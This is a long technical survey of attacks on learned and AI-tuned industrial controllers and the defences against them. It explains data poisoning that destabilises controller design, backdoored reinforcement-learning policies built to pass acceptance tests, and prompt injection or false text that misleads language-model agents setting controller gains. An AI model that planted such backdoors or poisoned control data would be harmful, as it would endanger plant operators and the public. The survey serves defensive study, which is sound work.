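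A certificate gives stronger assurance than a test because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated set can change a policy's action, or change it by more than a stated amount. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have adapted such proofs from image classification to policies that choose from a short list of actions, but it was unclear how to extend that approach to continuous actions, such as setting a valve position.

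A certificate for the policy limits the plant's behavior only under further assumptions. Suppose a proof shows that an error of up to 0.1 in the reading can't change the output of a policy for the one-line process by more than 0.1. The loop calculation then limits the deviation to 0.1/0.618, or about 0.16, provided that the proof covers every state the process visits and the model of the process is right. If the thermometer is off by 2 degrees, the error is larger than the proof covers, so the limit no longer holds.

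Making a policy less sensitive also has limits as a defence. Halving the linear controller's gain to about 0.3 halves L and reduces the effect of a brief false reading, but it raises the ordinary cost by about 32%, and a constant reading error moves the process equally far at any gain. For a learned policy, the worthwhile improvement comes from removing jumps that serve no purpose, such as those that produced the L of 10.

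### Whether false readings can reach the controller

Many of these studies let the attacker change every reading by any amount up to a limit, a common kind of limit in studies of robustness, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020). This simplifies calculation, but a real attacker has to get the chosen numbers into the controller, often through many sensors at once and again at every step.

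The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it would be noticed, since a residual test can miss a large change if the altered measurements are consistent with each other. Tjhay and colleagues limit their perturbations to 10%, following an earlier paper's statement that grid state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. That threshold can't hold for every grid, because it depends on how accurate the meters are and how many of them overlap.

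A study of traffic signals shows how much these practical limits can matter. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real junction in Cologne with a learned controller that chooses a signal phase every 10 seconds. Vehicles report their presence by radio, and the controller receives the queue length and longest wait for each of eight lanes. The realistic attacker can add invented vehicles to the two lanes of one approach, up to 20 per lane in the largest case, but can't erase real vehicles or alter reports from other approaches.

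| Attacker | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | about 5 s |
| Adds random numbers of vehicles to one approach | about 10 s |
| Watches one approach and the signals, and imitates the controller | about 15–16 s |
| Always reports the longest permitted queue, with no knowledge of the controller | about 17 s |
| Knows the controller in full, but can only add vehicles to one approach | about 17 s |
| Knows the controller in full and can alter every report in either direction | about 56 s |

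The last attacker, the kind that many simulations assume, caused 51 extra seconds of delay, compared with at most 12 for attackers with realistic access. When the attacker could only add vehicles to one approach, full knowledge of the controller gave it no advantage over always reporting the longest queue. Imitating the controller did, however, let the attacker shorten the wait on its own approach at the expense of the others.

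Even the realistic attack depends on how the junction collects its reports. Saleh and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the combined report for an approach, which might take one compromised device or many false identities. They do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass as 20. The demonstration-guided study of robot controllers went further and ran its attack on a physical mobile robot. But its attacker alters the observation on its way to the policy, so the test shows more about how a real machine responds to false data than about how an attacker would get such data past a real sensor.

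The crude traffic attack also shows a limit of robust training. Smoothing the policy would do little to stop it, because twenty invented vehicles in a lane are a large perturbation, and a controller should give a long queue more green time. The junction needs an independent way to check that the vehicles exist, such as a detector in the road.

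## Corrupted training data, simulators and model updates

The attacks on the traffic and voltage controllers began after training had finished. An attacker can also tamper earlier with the records, simulator or software used to produce a controller, and leave before it goes into service. Every reading and command may then be genuine even though the policy is wrong. A controller that nobody has tampered with can also be wrong if the plant has changed since engineers collected the data.

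### From plant logs to a running controller

Most learned controllers begin with a log of plant data. Engineers clean the log and train a policy either directly on it or in a simulator built from it. They then test and install the policy, and some teams retrain it as new data come in, as Luo and colleagues did every day. Several organisations usually share this work. Each stage relies on an assumption that one of these organisations, or an intruder using one of their accounts, could violate.

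| Stage | What the operator takes for granted | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant logs | The stored readings are what the sensors measured | Plant staff, the company hosting the data, an intruder at either |
| Simulator | It responds to actions as the plant does | The engineers who built it, anyone who can alter the logs they fitted it to |
| Training | The program pursued the agreed objective on the agreed data | The AI vendor, its cloud host, the supplier of a pre-trained network |
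| Validation | The test data are independent of the training data | Operator and vendor, anyone who altered the logs behind both sets |
| Deployment | The installed file is the one that passed the tests | The integrator, the OT supplier, an intruder on the control computer |
| Retraining | New data describe the present plant in normal operation | All of the above, and anyone who can influence a live sensor |

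CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to agree on responsibilities with the maker of the AI system, the OT supplier and any integrator. They also warn that gathering plant data in one place is risky because an intruder can use it to plan a more targeted attack.

Errors in a simulator can produce a bad controller even without an intruder. RL maximises reward in simulation, so it can learn behaviour that is rewarded only because the simulator is wrong. For instance, if the simulator leaves out the wear from starting a chiller, the policy may learn to switch chillers on and off every few minutes. At Yokkaichi, engineers checked their simulator-trained controller against past and live plant data, which should reveal many such errors. The check is much weaker if the simulator and the test data both come from the same falsified logs, because the simulator's predictions will match the test data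 even where both are wrong.

### How altered records change a gain

Data poisoning means altering the data a program learns from. Its effect is easiest to trace in a linear process. An engineer can compute the controller's gain from a model fitted to the records or directly from the records. In both cases the gain is a short list of numbers, and an engineer can use algebra to work out exactly how false records change them.

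Someone could falsify the records of the earlier process x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) so that they fit x(k+1) = −x(k) + u(k). On the real process, the rule u = −gx multiplies the error by 1 − g at each step, so it is stable for any gain g between 0 and 2. On the process in the false records, it would multiply the error by −1 − g, so g would have to be between −2 and 0, and no gain is stable for both. An engineer who computes the optimal gain from the false records, with the usual cost of x² + u², gets −0.618 instead of 0.618. With that gain, an error of 4 degrees on the real process grows to 6.5, 10.5 and 16.9 degrees over the next three steps.

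*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen to any controllable linear process whose full state the sensors measure. The false records describe a plant whose matrix A has become A + δI, where I is the identity matrix. Whatever gain the engineer chooses, this adds δ to every eigenvalue (the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each step). If δ is 2 or more, or −2 or less, every gain that stabilises the plant in the records makes the real plant unstable. In the example above, δ is −2. The attacker must be able to read the records and rewrite the states in them, but does not need to know the plant's equations or the design method.

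Digge and colleagues also proved that 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of alteration. Below it, some gain stabilises both plants, but a particular design method may not choose such a gain. With δ = −1, for example, the false records of the one-line process show an error that disappears by itself after one step. The optimal gain is then zero, so the controller leaves the real error unchanged.

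Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated batch reactor with four states and two inputs, using 15 samples and δ = −2. The design software reported a stable loop, but the simulated reactor diverged exponentially. Moderate measurement noise did not change the outcome. They consider the attack hard to detect because the false records are consistent with a linear plant. A program that checks only for consistency would miss it, but an engineer who plotted the readings would have good reason to be suspicious, because the falsified values soon grew well beyond the true ones.

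### Smaller changes to the data

Russo and Proutiere believed their 2021 paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, was the first to analyze this problem. They mainly studied virtual reference feedback tuning, in which an engineer specifies how the finished loop should respond and the method computes the controller's parameters directly from experimental data. Their attacker knows the design method but not the plant, and can alter both the recorded commands and measurements.

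The test system was a simulated flexible transmission, a common benchmark for control design, with 512 data points per experiment. The table shows the share of 512 simulations that ended in an unstable loop when the experiment used random commands. Alteration sizes are percentages of the overall size of the recorded signal.

| Change to the recorded commands | Measurements changed by 1% | By 3.7% | By 5.7% |
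|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise amounting to 20% of the commands did little damage, so the choice of alteration mattered more than its size. Still, 20% is not a minimal change, and the operator could check for it, having chosen the commands and being able to keep a separate copy. When the commands were not altered, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable at any of the sizes tested. Digge and colleagues do not alter the commands, partly because a planner might notice.

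Russo and Proutiere also derived an upper limit on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters. The limit is lower when the experiment is more informative, meaning that its commands make the plant respond in more varied ways. In the simulations, however, informative data did not reliably protect the loop. With the largest alterations, random commands led to instability in 88.9% of cases and a step command in 1.6%. With 20% changes to the commands and 1% changes to the measurements, the step command led to instability in 47% of cases and random commands in none. The attack was designed to maximise the controller's design error, not to make the loop unstable, which may explain the irregular pattern.

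A companion study, *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021), applied the method to ventilation in a simulated replica of an apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab in Stockholm. With clean data, three of the four set-ups kept the temperature within about 0.1 °C of the target on average. Poisoned data made control substantially worse, and controllers computed from 100 data points withstood the attack better than those computed from 1,000. Collecting more data therefore does not by itself protect a controller if the attacker can alter all of it.

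### Whether the records can reveal the alteration

Altered data can also pass a residual check. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who compares the records with every plausible model and calculates an anomaly score from the best fit. In simulation, the controller designed from the poisoned data gave a largest growth factor of 2.67 per step, while the score stayed practically at zero. An existing attack method that altered the data by a comparable amount reached a factor of 1.23 and raised the score to about 22,000. The study assumes that the attacker knows the true plant, the design method and the check.

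Reversing the sign of every temperature error in records of x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) makes them fit x(k+1) = x(k) − u(k) perfectly. The residual is no larger than before, but the optimal gain has the wrong sign. An engineer would reject the fitted model at once, because it implies that cooling warms the water. Tsuboi and colleagues assume that the designer has no prior knowledge of what the actuators do. The tests that Luo and colleagues wrote for their chiller networks contain this kind of knowledge.

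Without such knowledge, no analysis of the records can establish whether they were poisoned. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that the poisoned records of one plant can be identical to the honest records of another, so any detector has to give the same result for both. Extra sensors can solve this problem in a power grid, where the operator knows H, the relation between the states and the meters, but they do not solve it here because the designer has to learn that relation from the same records.

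Shinohara and colleagues also show that unprotected records cannot improve a worst-case guarantee if an attacker can alter them arbitrarily. A controller designed only from the stored data can't guarantee a limit on a quantity whose records are unprotected. They assume the attacker knows everything about the plant and its data, which they call unrealistic. A real operator may learn a lot from unprotected logs, but has no proof that a limit will hold.

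### Backdoors

A destabilising gain soon becomes apparent because it acts on every error, but a fault in a neural network can be much harder to detect. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence, describes a backdoored policy as one that acts almost like a clean policy on ordinary inputs but switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a change to a single input or a pattern spread over several steps.

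Standard acceptance tests measure how well a policy performs on ordinary inputs, and a backdoored policy is designed to perform well on those. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) explicitly require the policy to be close to optimal without the trigger so that it passes testing. They demonstrate such policies in a simulated case study.

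Longer tests would help little. Suppose the trigger is a combination of four readings, each within a band that covers 1% of the sensor's range. If the readings are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a random input has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching. A test of a million steps would have about a 1% chance of including the trigger, and at five minutes per step it would take nine and a half years. A linear controller with one fixed gain cannot contain such a trigger, because its response to an error of 4 degrees is always four times its response to an error of 1 degree.

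*PNAct* (2025) studies backdoors in safe reinforcement learning. It describes how a backdoor could reach a user who outsources the training or downloads a pre-trained policy, perhaps adjusts it, and then deploys it. Safety training therefore offers no assurance to a user who does not trust whoever carried it out.

A backdoor has also worked on a physical machine. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports tests on a TurtleBot3, a small mobile research robot, with printed patches on the floor as triggers. The robot's policy also used sensor readings that the attacker could not control, which made a fixed trigger unreliable. An attack designed for this problem worked better than earlier ones, and the robot still performed its normal task well.

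That laboratory result does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in a working plant's controller. But an absence of public cases would be weak reassurance, because a policy with a backdoor looks like a good policy until someone triggers the backdoor.

### Drift and its imitation

A model trained on uncorrupted data becomes inaccurate when the plant changes, for instance when scale builds up in a chiller. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this as model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as a model receives data unlike its training data. Drift and poisoning can look the same to an operator.

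Suppose a controller aims to remove the whole temperature error in one step. With a clean chiller, one unit of action cools the water by one degree, so the right gain is 1. If fouling halves the effect, the predictions become inaccurate, and retraining raises the gain to 2, which corrects for the fouling. If the chiller is still clean but an attacker has falsified the records to show the same halved effect, retraining also raises the gain to 2, and an error of 4 degrees then alternates between −4 and 4 at every step. The records are identical in the two cases, so to tell them apart someone has to inspect the chiller or check a measurement that the attacker could not reach.

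*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) makes the same distinction for data streams in general. Poisoned examples can look like the first signs of a real change, and an attacker can add them while a real change is under way. An operator who has just found a fouled chiller may attribute odd data to it and not look for another cause.

### The security cost of retraining

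Retraining a model can correct for drift, but it also gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the model. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) makes this argument about attack detectors that are periodically retrained on data from the plant they protect. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied attacks that corrupt such detectors during training much less than attacks that evade them afterwards. The existing studies also focus on detectors that keep learning in service, and less work examines how an attacker could contaminate the first training set.

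*Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes how slowly falsified sensor readings can pass both an intrusion detector and a drift detector, so that the system records them as normal. It says such attacks have happened, and gives the example of an intruder who reached the control panel of a water treatment plant and tried to set dangerous values. As described, that incident was direct tampering with a running plant, so it does not show that anyone has slowly poisoned an industrial model.

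A detector that learns from a longer history is harder to mislead gradually, but it adjusts more slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose a detector compares a thermometer's reading with the thermometer's own average over the past 30 days and raises an alarm at a difference of 0.5 °C. A false reading that rises by 0.03 °C a day never triggers the alarm, and the error reaches 2 °C in a little over two months. With a one-year average, the rise would have to stay below about 0.0027 °C a day to avoid the alarm, so the same error would take two years. But if a recalibration shifted the readings by 0.6 °C, the alarm would stay on for two months with the one-year average, compared with five days with the 30-day average.

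A controller influences the data used to retrain it. If someone corrupted a policy like the one in the chiller plants, its actions would also determine which situations its successor learned from.

### What the defences can catch

Provenance records document where data came from, who changed them and when. Kept in protected storage, they can reveal changes made to a reading after the plant recorded it. They can't show that the reading was true when it was recorded, so they don't reveal a falsified sensor. A protected copy of the commands is easy to add and would expose the altered commands in Russo and Proutiere's experiments, but not the attacks of Digge and colleagues or Tsuboi and colleagues, which change only the recorded states.

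A digital signature on a model lets the control computer verify that the file is the one the signer released. This detects tampering between the vendor and the plant, but not a backdoor introduced during training, because the vendor signs the model with the backdoor already in it.

Engineers normally hold out part of the log to test the model. If an attacker has poisoned the whole log, the held-out part is false too, and the wrong model predicts it well. A few measurements from a protected source are a better test. In the first example of poisoning, the wrong model predicts that an error of 4 degrees will become −4 if the controller does nothing. One genuine trial would show that it stays at 4.

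Shinohara and colleagues build a controller on this principle. At first it uses only records from protected storage and adds a small random signal to its commands. Once the live measurements contain enough variety, it calculates what the unprotected records should have been, identifies the alterations, and continues with the repaired data. In theory, about 15 steps are enough with one actuator and a memory of four steps, or 75 minutes at the chillers' pace. The theory assumes a linear process without noise, enough protected sensors to determine the full state, and genuine live measurements. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both the stored and the live data to future work.

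Staged release gives a new model authority over the plant in steps, as at Yokkaichi, where for six months the controller could only make proposals. This works well against a grossly wrong gain. A controller with a gain of −0.618 would propose heating water that was already too warm, and an operator could reject the proposal before it reached a valve. A backdoor, however, would probably stay inactive throughout the trial. Slow poisoning is also hard to notice if the operator compares each version only with the previous one, so it makes sense to compare each one with the version from commissioning as well.

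Restoring an earlier model helps only if the operator has kept one from before the corruption. In the example with the 30-day average, an operator who kept a month of versions would have no clean one left by the time the error reached 2 °C. An older version may be clean but no longer fit the equipment, so engineers would have to test it against the current plant first. They would also have to remove the false records, or the next retraining would corrupt the model again.

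## AI agents that change a controller's settings during operation

Engineers can test a retrained model before it takes over a plant, but they have less opportunity to check the changes a language-model agent makes to a controller's settings during operation, because a new setting can take effect at the next control step. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model that can look up information, run other programs and act on the results. Tuning a controller takes time and expert knowledge, so an agent that did it well would save labour. Relying on one assumes that the settings come from a trusted source and that a setting which keeps the process stable also keeps it safe.

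### What the agents supply

In most published designs, a conventional controller still calculates every command. The agent changes the gains, cost weights, setpoints or forecasts that go into the calculation.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents for production lines that pull a long sheet of material over a series of rollers, for instance to print or coat it. The wrong tension can wrinkle or damage the sheet. The agents fit a model of the line to operating data, use the model to tune three kinds of controller, and choose one. They then adjust the chosen controller's gains according to how the line responds.

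The agents first tuned a controller on a deliberately inaccurate model. After two revisions, its typical tension error had fallen from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, a 56% drop. The final error was 35% smaller than that of an MPC baseline. The abstract mentions a "lab-scale" line, but the line in the experiments was a second simulation, and the team leaves hardware tests to future work.

The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes similar designs in which a language model repeatedly revises a PID controller after observing the system's response. Other teams use language models to adjust MPC. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the model turns an instruction such as "Reverse the car!" into new cost weights and limits for the controller.

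*RobotxR1* (2025) reports a demonstration on a physical robot car. The team first made the car oscillate by setting the weight on its heading error to zero and requiring a one-metre safety margin on a narrow track. The language model then had to find settings for the instruction "Drive smoothly at 2m/s". *Before Parc Fermé* (2026), a follow-up on making the language model smaller, evaluated control quality in simulation and took deployment measurements on the car's onboard computer.

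InstructMPC, a design for small power grids, gives the language model less control over the system (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2025, *Context-Aware Model Predictive Control for Microgrid Energy Management via LLMs*). It uses the language model to forecast demand and leaves the controller's gains and weights unchanged. The test case is a university microgrid with solar panels, batteries and two workstations. When someone starts a computing job, the language model reads the logged command and rates the job's computing effort as low, medium or high. A linear formula converts the ratings into a power forecast, which the controller uses to plan how much energy to buy.

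Over three days of two-minute steps, this approach had a lower total penalty than using forecasts based on job data, such as the number of processor cores, or forecasts without any context. The penalty applied to deviations from a target battery charge and to energy traded with the grid, so it was not an electricity bill.

The December 2025 version of the paper calls this a numerical experiment. Its model lets the microgrid sell power, but *Bridging Natural Language and Microgrid Dynamics* (Bartels, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that the real installation can only buy it. The abstract of an April 2026 revision says that the team validated the strategy on the microgrid and significantly reduced electricity costs. The December figures alone can't support that claim.

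The robot car is therefore the clearest case of a language model changing a controller's settings on real equipment. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) reports live control of ground vehicles and drones, but its agents translate instructions into missions, and conventional software carries out the motion. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe agents for the French grid operator RTE that run studies only in a simulator, under human supervision.

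### The parameter channel and its two weak points

*Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) treats the parameter channel, which links the agent to the controller, as a target separate from the sensor and command channels. This channel carries the rule that turns measurements into actions. In an ordinary plant, engineers fix that rule in advance or let a simple program adjust it within limits they can audit. An agent's output is harder to predict because it depends on the language model's random variation, instructions, stored memory and any outside text it processes.

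An attacker could change a message on its way from the agent to the controller. Authentication protects against this by having the agent attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The controller rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Without authentication, the controller could send the gain it received back to the agent for comparison, but an attacker who can also alter the reply could hide the change.

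An attacker could instead mislead the agent itself. Authentication doesn't help then, because the agent sends the wrong gain with a valid code. One method is prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the agent will process as information. Ma and colleagues explain that this works because language models do not strictly separate their operator's rules from text supplied by users or the environment.

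The microgrid shows how outside text can get close to a control loop. Bartels and colleagues collect event announcements, scraped web data, the university schedule, workstation logs and messages from users. The project's website, OpenCEM, also lists local news and weather reports as useful inputs for InstructMPC. An attacker may be able to alter some of these sources without access to the plant's network.

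Text can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. If someone announces a day-long computing job that will never run, a language model that ignores every embedded instruction may still forecast high demand. This resembles a false sensor reading more than prompt injection, and the operator needs independent evidence to detect it.

False information in an agent's memory can have a lasting effect. The driving system in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* retrieves stored notes that link instructions to changes in settings, so a false note could influence every later answer that draws on it. Li and colleagues archive gains that have worked well so that later production runs can use them directly. A corrupted gain that got into the archive would also remain available to those runs.

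How much a misled agent can do depends on what the controller accepts from it. If the program accepts only permitted ratings, the three effort ratings in InstructMPC's final forecasting formula can add at most about 540 watts to the forecast, whatever the text contains. Over a whole day, 540 watts adds up to 13 kWh, more than the 10 kWh battery holds. But the controller receives a new measurement of the battery's charge every two minutes and can correct its plan, so the likely result is a higher cost.

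Wu and colleagues also prove that their program learns to ignore text unrelated to demand. The proof assumes that the relation between text and demand stays the same, so it doesn't cover a source whose announcements are accurate for months, until the program has learned to rely on them, and then false on a day the attacker chooses.

### Why the residual stays small

A changed gain can make a process behave very differently without causing a residual alarm. The reason is clearest in the one-line process

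x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

with an accurate sensor and an estimator that corrects its estimate x̂ by half the residual:

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.5(x(k) − x̂(k))

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u(k), so the estimation error halves at every step regardless of the command or the gain that produced it. Eslami and Yu show that the same cancellation occurs in larger linear systems if the estimator is located beside the controller and receives the same commands as the plant.

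With the optimal gain of 0.618, an error of 4 degrees falls to 1.53 and then 0.58. If someone changes the gain to 1.9, the error instead swings to −3.6, 3.24 and −2.92. With a gain of 2.1, the swings grow without end. In both cases the residual stays at zero if the initial estimate was right, because the estimator receives each command and correctly predicts the swing it causes.

Other alarms would still work, such as a high-temperature alarm, which goes off when the reading passes a fixed limit. A monitor with its own copy of the approved gain could also detect a gain that changed in transit, by calculating the expected command and comparing it with the actual one. But if the monitor takes its copy from a misled agent, both commands come from the same wrong gain and match.

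### Stable settings with large excursions

A controller can check a gain before applying it by combining it with the model of the plant, calculating the eigenvalues of the resulting loop, and rejecting the gain unless all of them have magnitude less than 1. This guarantees that any deviation eventually dies away in the model, but it doesn't limit how large the deviation may become before then.

This problem does not appear in the one-line process because that process has only one state. With a stable gain, its deviation shrinks at every step. With two states, one can temporarily increase the other even though both eventually go to zero.

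Suppose that, under a new gain, a tank and its inlet follow the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). The first state is the water level above its target in centimetres, and the second is the excess inflow in litres a second. At each step, 90% of the level's deviation remains, each litre a second of excess inflow adds 10 cm to it, and the excess inflow shrinks by 10%. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the gain passes the stability check.

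If the level starts on target with an excess inflow of 1 litre a second, the level after k steps is 10k × 0.9^(k−1) cm above target.

| Step | Level above target (cm) | Excess inflow (litres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 27.0 | 0.12 |
| 63 | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The deviation grows from 1 to almost 39 before it dies away. If the tank has only 30 cm of spare height, it overflows at the fifth step.

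This growth comes from the 10 in the corner of the matrix. If that number were zero, both deviations would shrink from the first step, even with eigenvalues of 0.99. With the 10 in place, the peak is about 10 if the eigenvalues are 0.5 and about 370 if they are 0.99. Eslami and Yu prove more generally that where a gain can produce such coupling between states, a check that accepts every eigenvalue below 1 puts no upper limit on the growth.

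The factor of 39 also depends on the units. If the inflow is measured in tenths of a litre per second, it starts at 10 instead of 1, so the same rise in the level is growth by a factor of only 3.9, even though the tank still overflows. An engineer can avoid this by expressing each deviation as a fraction of its permitted range, so that any value above 1 means the process has exceeded a limit.

### A vehicle that passes the stability check

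Eslami and Yu tested the idea on a simulated vehicle. The model tracks sideways speed, rate of turn, distance from the intended path and roll angle. The controller steers the front and rear wheels 20 times a second, and the agent sends a new gain once a second.

With the original gain, the largest eigenvalue was 0.854 and a deviation could grow at most 3.07-fold. A malicious gain raised the largest eigenvalue to 0.908, which still passed the check, but it increased the peak growth to 244.3-fold. The peak came one second after the change, just when the agent would be sending its next update, so the agent could not have prevented it even if it had recognised the problem at once.

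The factor of 244 describes the worst starting condition and combines four quantities measured in different units, so it would change if other units were used. It doesn't mean that a real car would end up 244 times as far from its lane. Eslami and Yu suggest that the vehicle could leave its lane or need more steering than its wheels can provide. Their linear model cannot show what happens after the steering reaches its limit, and they did not test a physical vehicle.

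They also assume an attacker who knows the vehicle's equations and original gain and can read the parameter channel. The simulation contains no language model and puts the malicious gain directly into the loop, so it does not test whether misleading text could make an agent produce those eight numbers. An attacker could deliver them more directly by altering the message in transit, which authentication can prevent. But an agent could also propose a gain with a large transient by mistake, and a stability check would accept that gain too.

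In another simulation, the gain changed only slightly at each update. The loop became unstable after 138 updates, or a little over two minutes. A stability check would have rejected that gain, but by then the vehicle would have had almost no margin left for differences between the model and the real vehicle.

### Limits on what an agent may change

A safety filter on the commands can act only after the controller has adopted a bad gain, so it makes sense to check the gain beforehand as well. Eslami and Yu suggest calculating the gain's peak growth and rejecting the gain if this exceeds a fixed limit. For a known linear model, a computer can do this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself. In the vehicle simulation, any limit between 3.07 and 244.3 would have accepted the original gain and rejected the malicious one.

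When the exact matrix isn't available, the Kreiss constant can give upper and lower bounds on the growth. For the malicious gain, the bounds were 125 and 1,364. The upper bound is more than five times the true peak, so a controller that relied on it would also reject some acceptable gains. Eslami and Yu call their detection ideas preliminary and did not test a detector.

The roll-to-roll system includes a related check. Before deploying new gains, it simulates the line and requires the motor commands to stay within limits on size and rate of change. It also requires performance to improve, and the largest deviation from the target to stay within a tolerance even if the model's parameters are somewhat wrong. The check therefore covers large transients as well as stability. Li and colleagues used it in simulations where the agents were trying to improve the controller and nobody attacked them.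 The check depends on a model that the system refits to operating data, so falsified data could weaken the check.

A limit on how much a gain can change at each update would have stopped the sudden attack on the vehicle, which changed the gain by about as much as its original size. It would not have stopped the gradual attack, in which each step was only about 0.2% of the original gain and the total change reached about 27% before the loop became unstable. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the total distance from an approved gain. Eslami and Yu propose monitoring the stability margin for a steady decline, which could detect the same kind of drift, but this too is untested.

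The controller should also wait between updates, because switching quickly between two gains can make the system unstable even if each gain is stable on its own. Suppose the tank's matrix alternates at every step with one that has rows (0.9, 0) and (10, 0.9). With either matrix alone, every deviation eventually dies away, but alternating between them multiplies some deviations by about 100 every two steps. Eslami and Yu assume that each gain stays in place long enough to prevent this, but an actual controller would have to enforce the waiting time.

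Engineers can also restrict the agent to settings they have approved in advance. The language model for on-board driving may change only named parameters, each within a valid range. *AgenticControl* (2025), which designs controllers in simulation, also sets ranges for its parameters. Separate ranges don't guarantee that every combination is safe, because the growth in the tank example depends on the whole matrix. A short list of complete settings gives more assurance because engineers can test each one. The agent, or an attacker who has misled it, could still choose an unsuitable setting or switch too often, but could not add a new one. The published tests of range limits measure how well a controller performs and do not include an attacker trying to get around the limits.

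Human approval works best when settings change rarely. No operator could review a new vehicle gain every second, and few could judge a list of eight numbers. A plot of the simulated response would be more useful, because it would show an operator that the tank is going to overflow. Operators at Yokkaichi could judge the valve settings they reviewed more easily because they already ran that process by hand. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes designs for industrial plants that simulate and validate each action the agent proposes. If the agent runs out of attempts, these designs hand control to a conservative fallback or a human operator. This handover protects the plant when the agent fails to find an acceptable action, but not when a dangerous setting passes validation on the first attempt. That is one reason official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions.

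## Limits and fallbacks placed around a learned controller

Engineers who cannot verify a learned controller can still limit what it does to the plant. They leave optimisation to the learned controller and add a simpler component, which they can check thoroughly, to block or replace any command that could cause harm. This safeguard works the same way whether the dangerous command comes from poor training, a backdoor or a misled agent.

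Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change, and flag unusual values. He also wants a person to approve changes that affect safety.

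Fixed limits are easy to implement and test, but they don't account for the state of the process. If a tank must never fill above 10 metres, a rise of half a metre in one minute is harmless at 5 metres but causes an overflow at 9.8 metres. A cap on the fill rate strict enough for a nearly full tank would make an empty one very slow to fill. More advanced safeguards therefore take the measured level into account.

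### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update running control software. The idea predates today's neural controllers, since *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts its origin 20 years earlier.

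The safe controller only has to keep the process safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. It does not have to do the same job as the controller it replaces, so it can be simple enough to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safe controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

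For the tank, the safe controller could close the inlet valve. Suppose the level can rise by at most 1 metre a minute, the valve takes one minute to close, and the monitor checks the level once a minute. The monitor must switch as soon as it reads more than 8 metres. In the worst case, the level is exactly 8 metres at one check and 9 at the next, and it reaches 10 while the valve closes. If an old valve takes two minutes to close, the level reaches 11.

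This rule stops the learned controller from using the top 2 metres of the tank, even when the water is rising slowly. In general, the monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the process leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. If engineers can prove recovery from only part of that set, the monitor switches earlier than necessary and some of the savings are lost.

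*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the main difficulty in designing a Simplex system. Its rule for autonomous vehicles calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the near future. If any of them overlaps with an obstacle, or with a position that another vehicle could reach, the safe controller takes over. This lets the vehicle drive closer to obstacles than a fixed distance rule would, but the calculation must finish in time for the next command.

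In the traditional design, once the safe controller takes over, it stays in control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to a neural controller and to retrain that controller after it proposes an unsafe action. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Automatic return is convenient after a brief disturbance, but after an attack it could put a compromised program back in control of the plant. In the chiller plants, an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

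### Shields and predictive filters

A shield removes unsafe actions from a learned controller's options and lets the controller choose among the rest. Engineers write the safety requirements as a formal specification and combine it with a simplified model of the plant that lists its possible states. A program then works out, for every state, which actions would make a later violation unavoidable.

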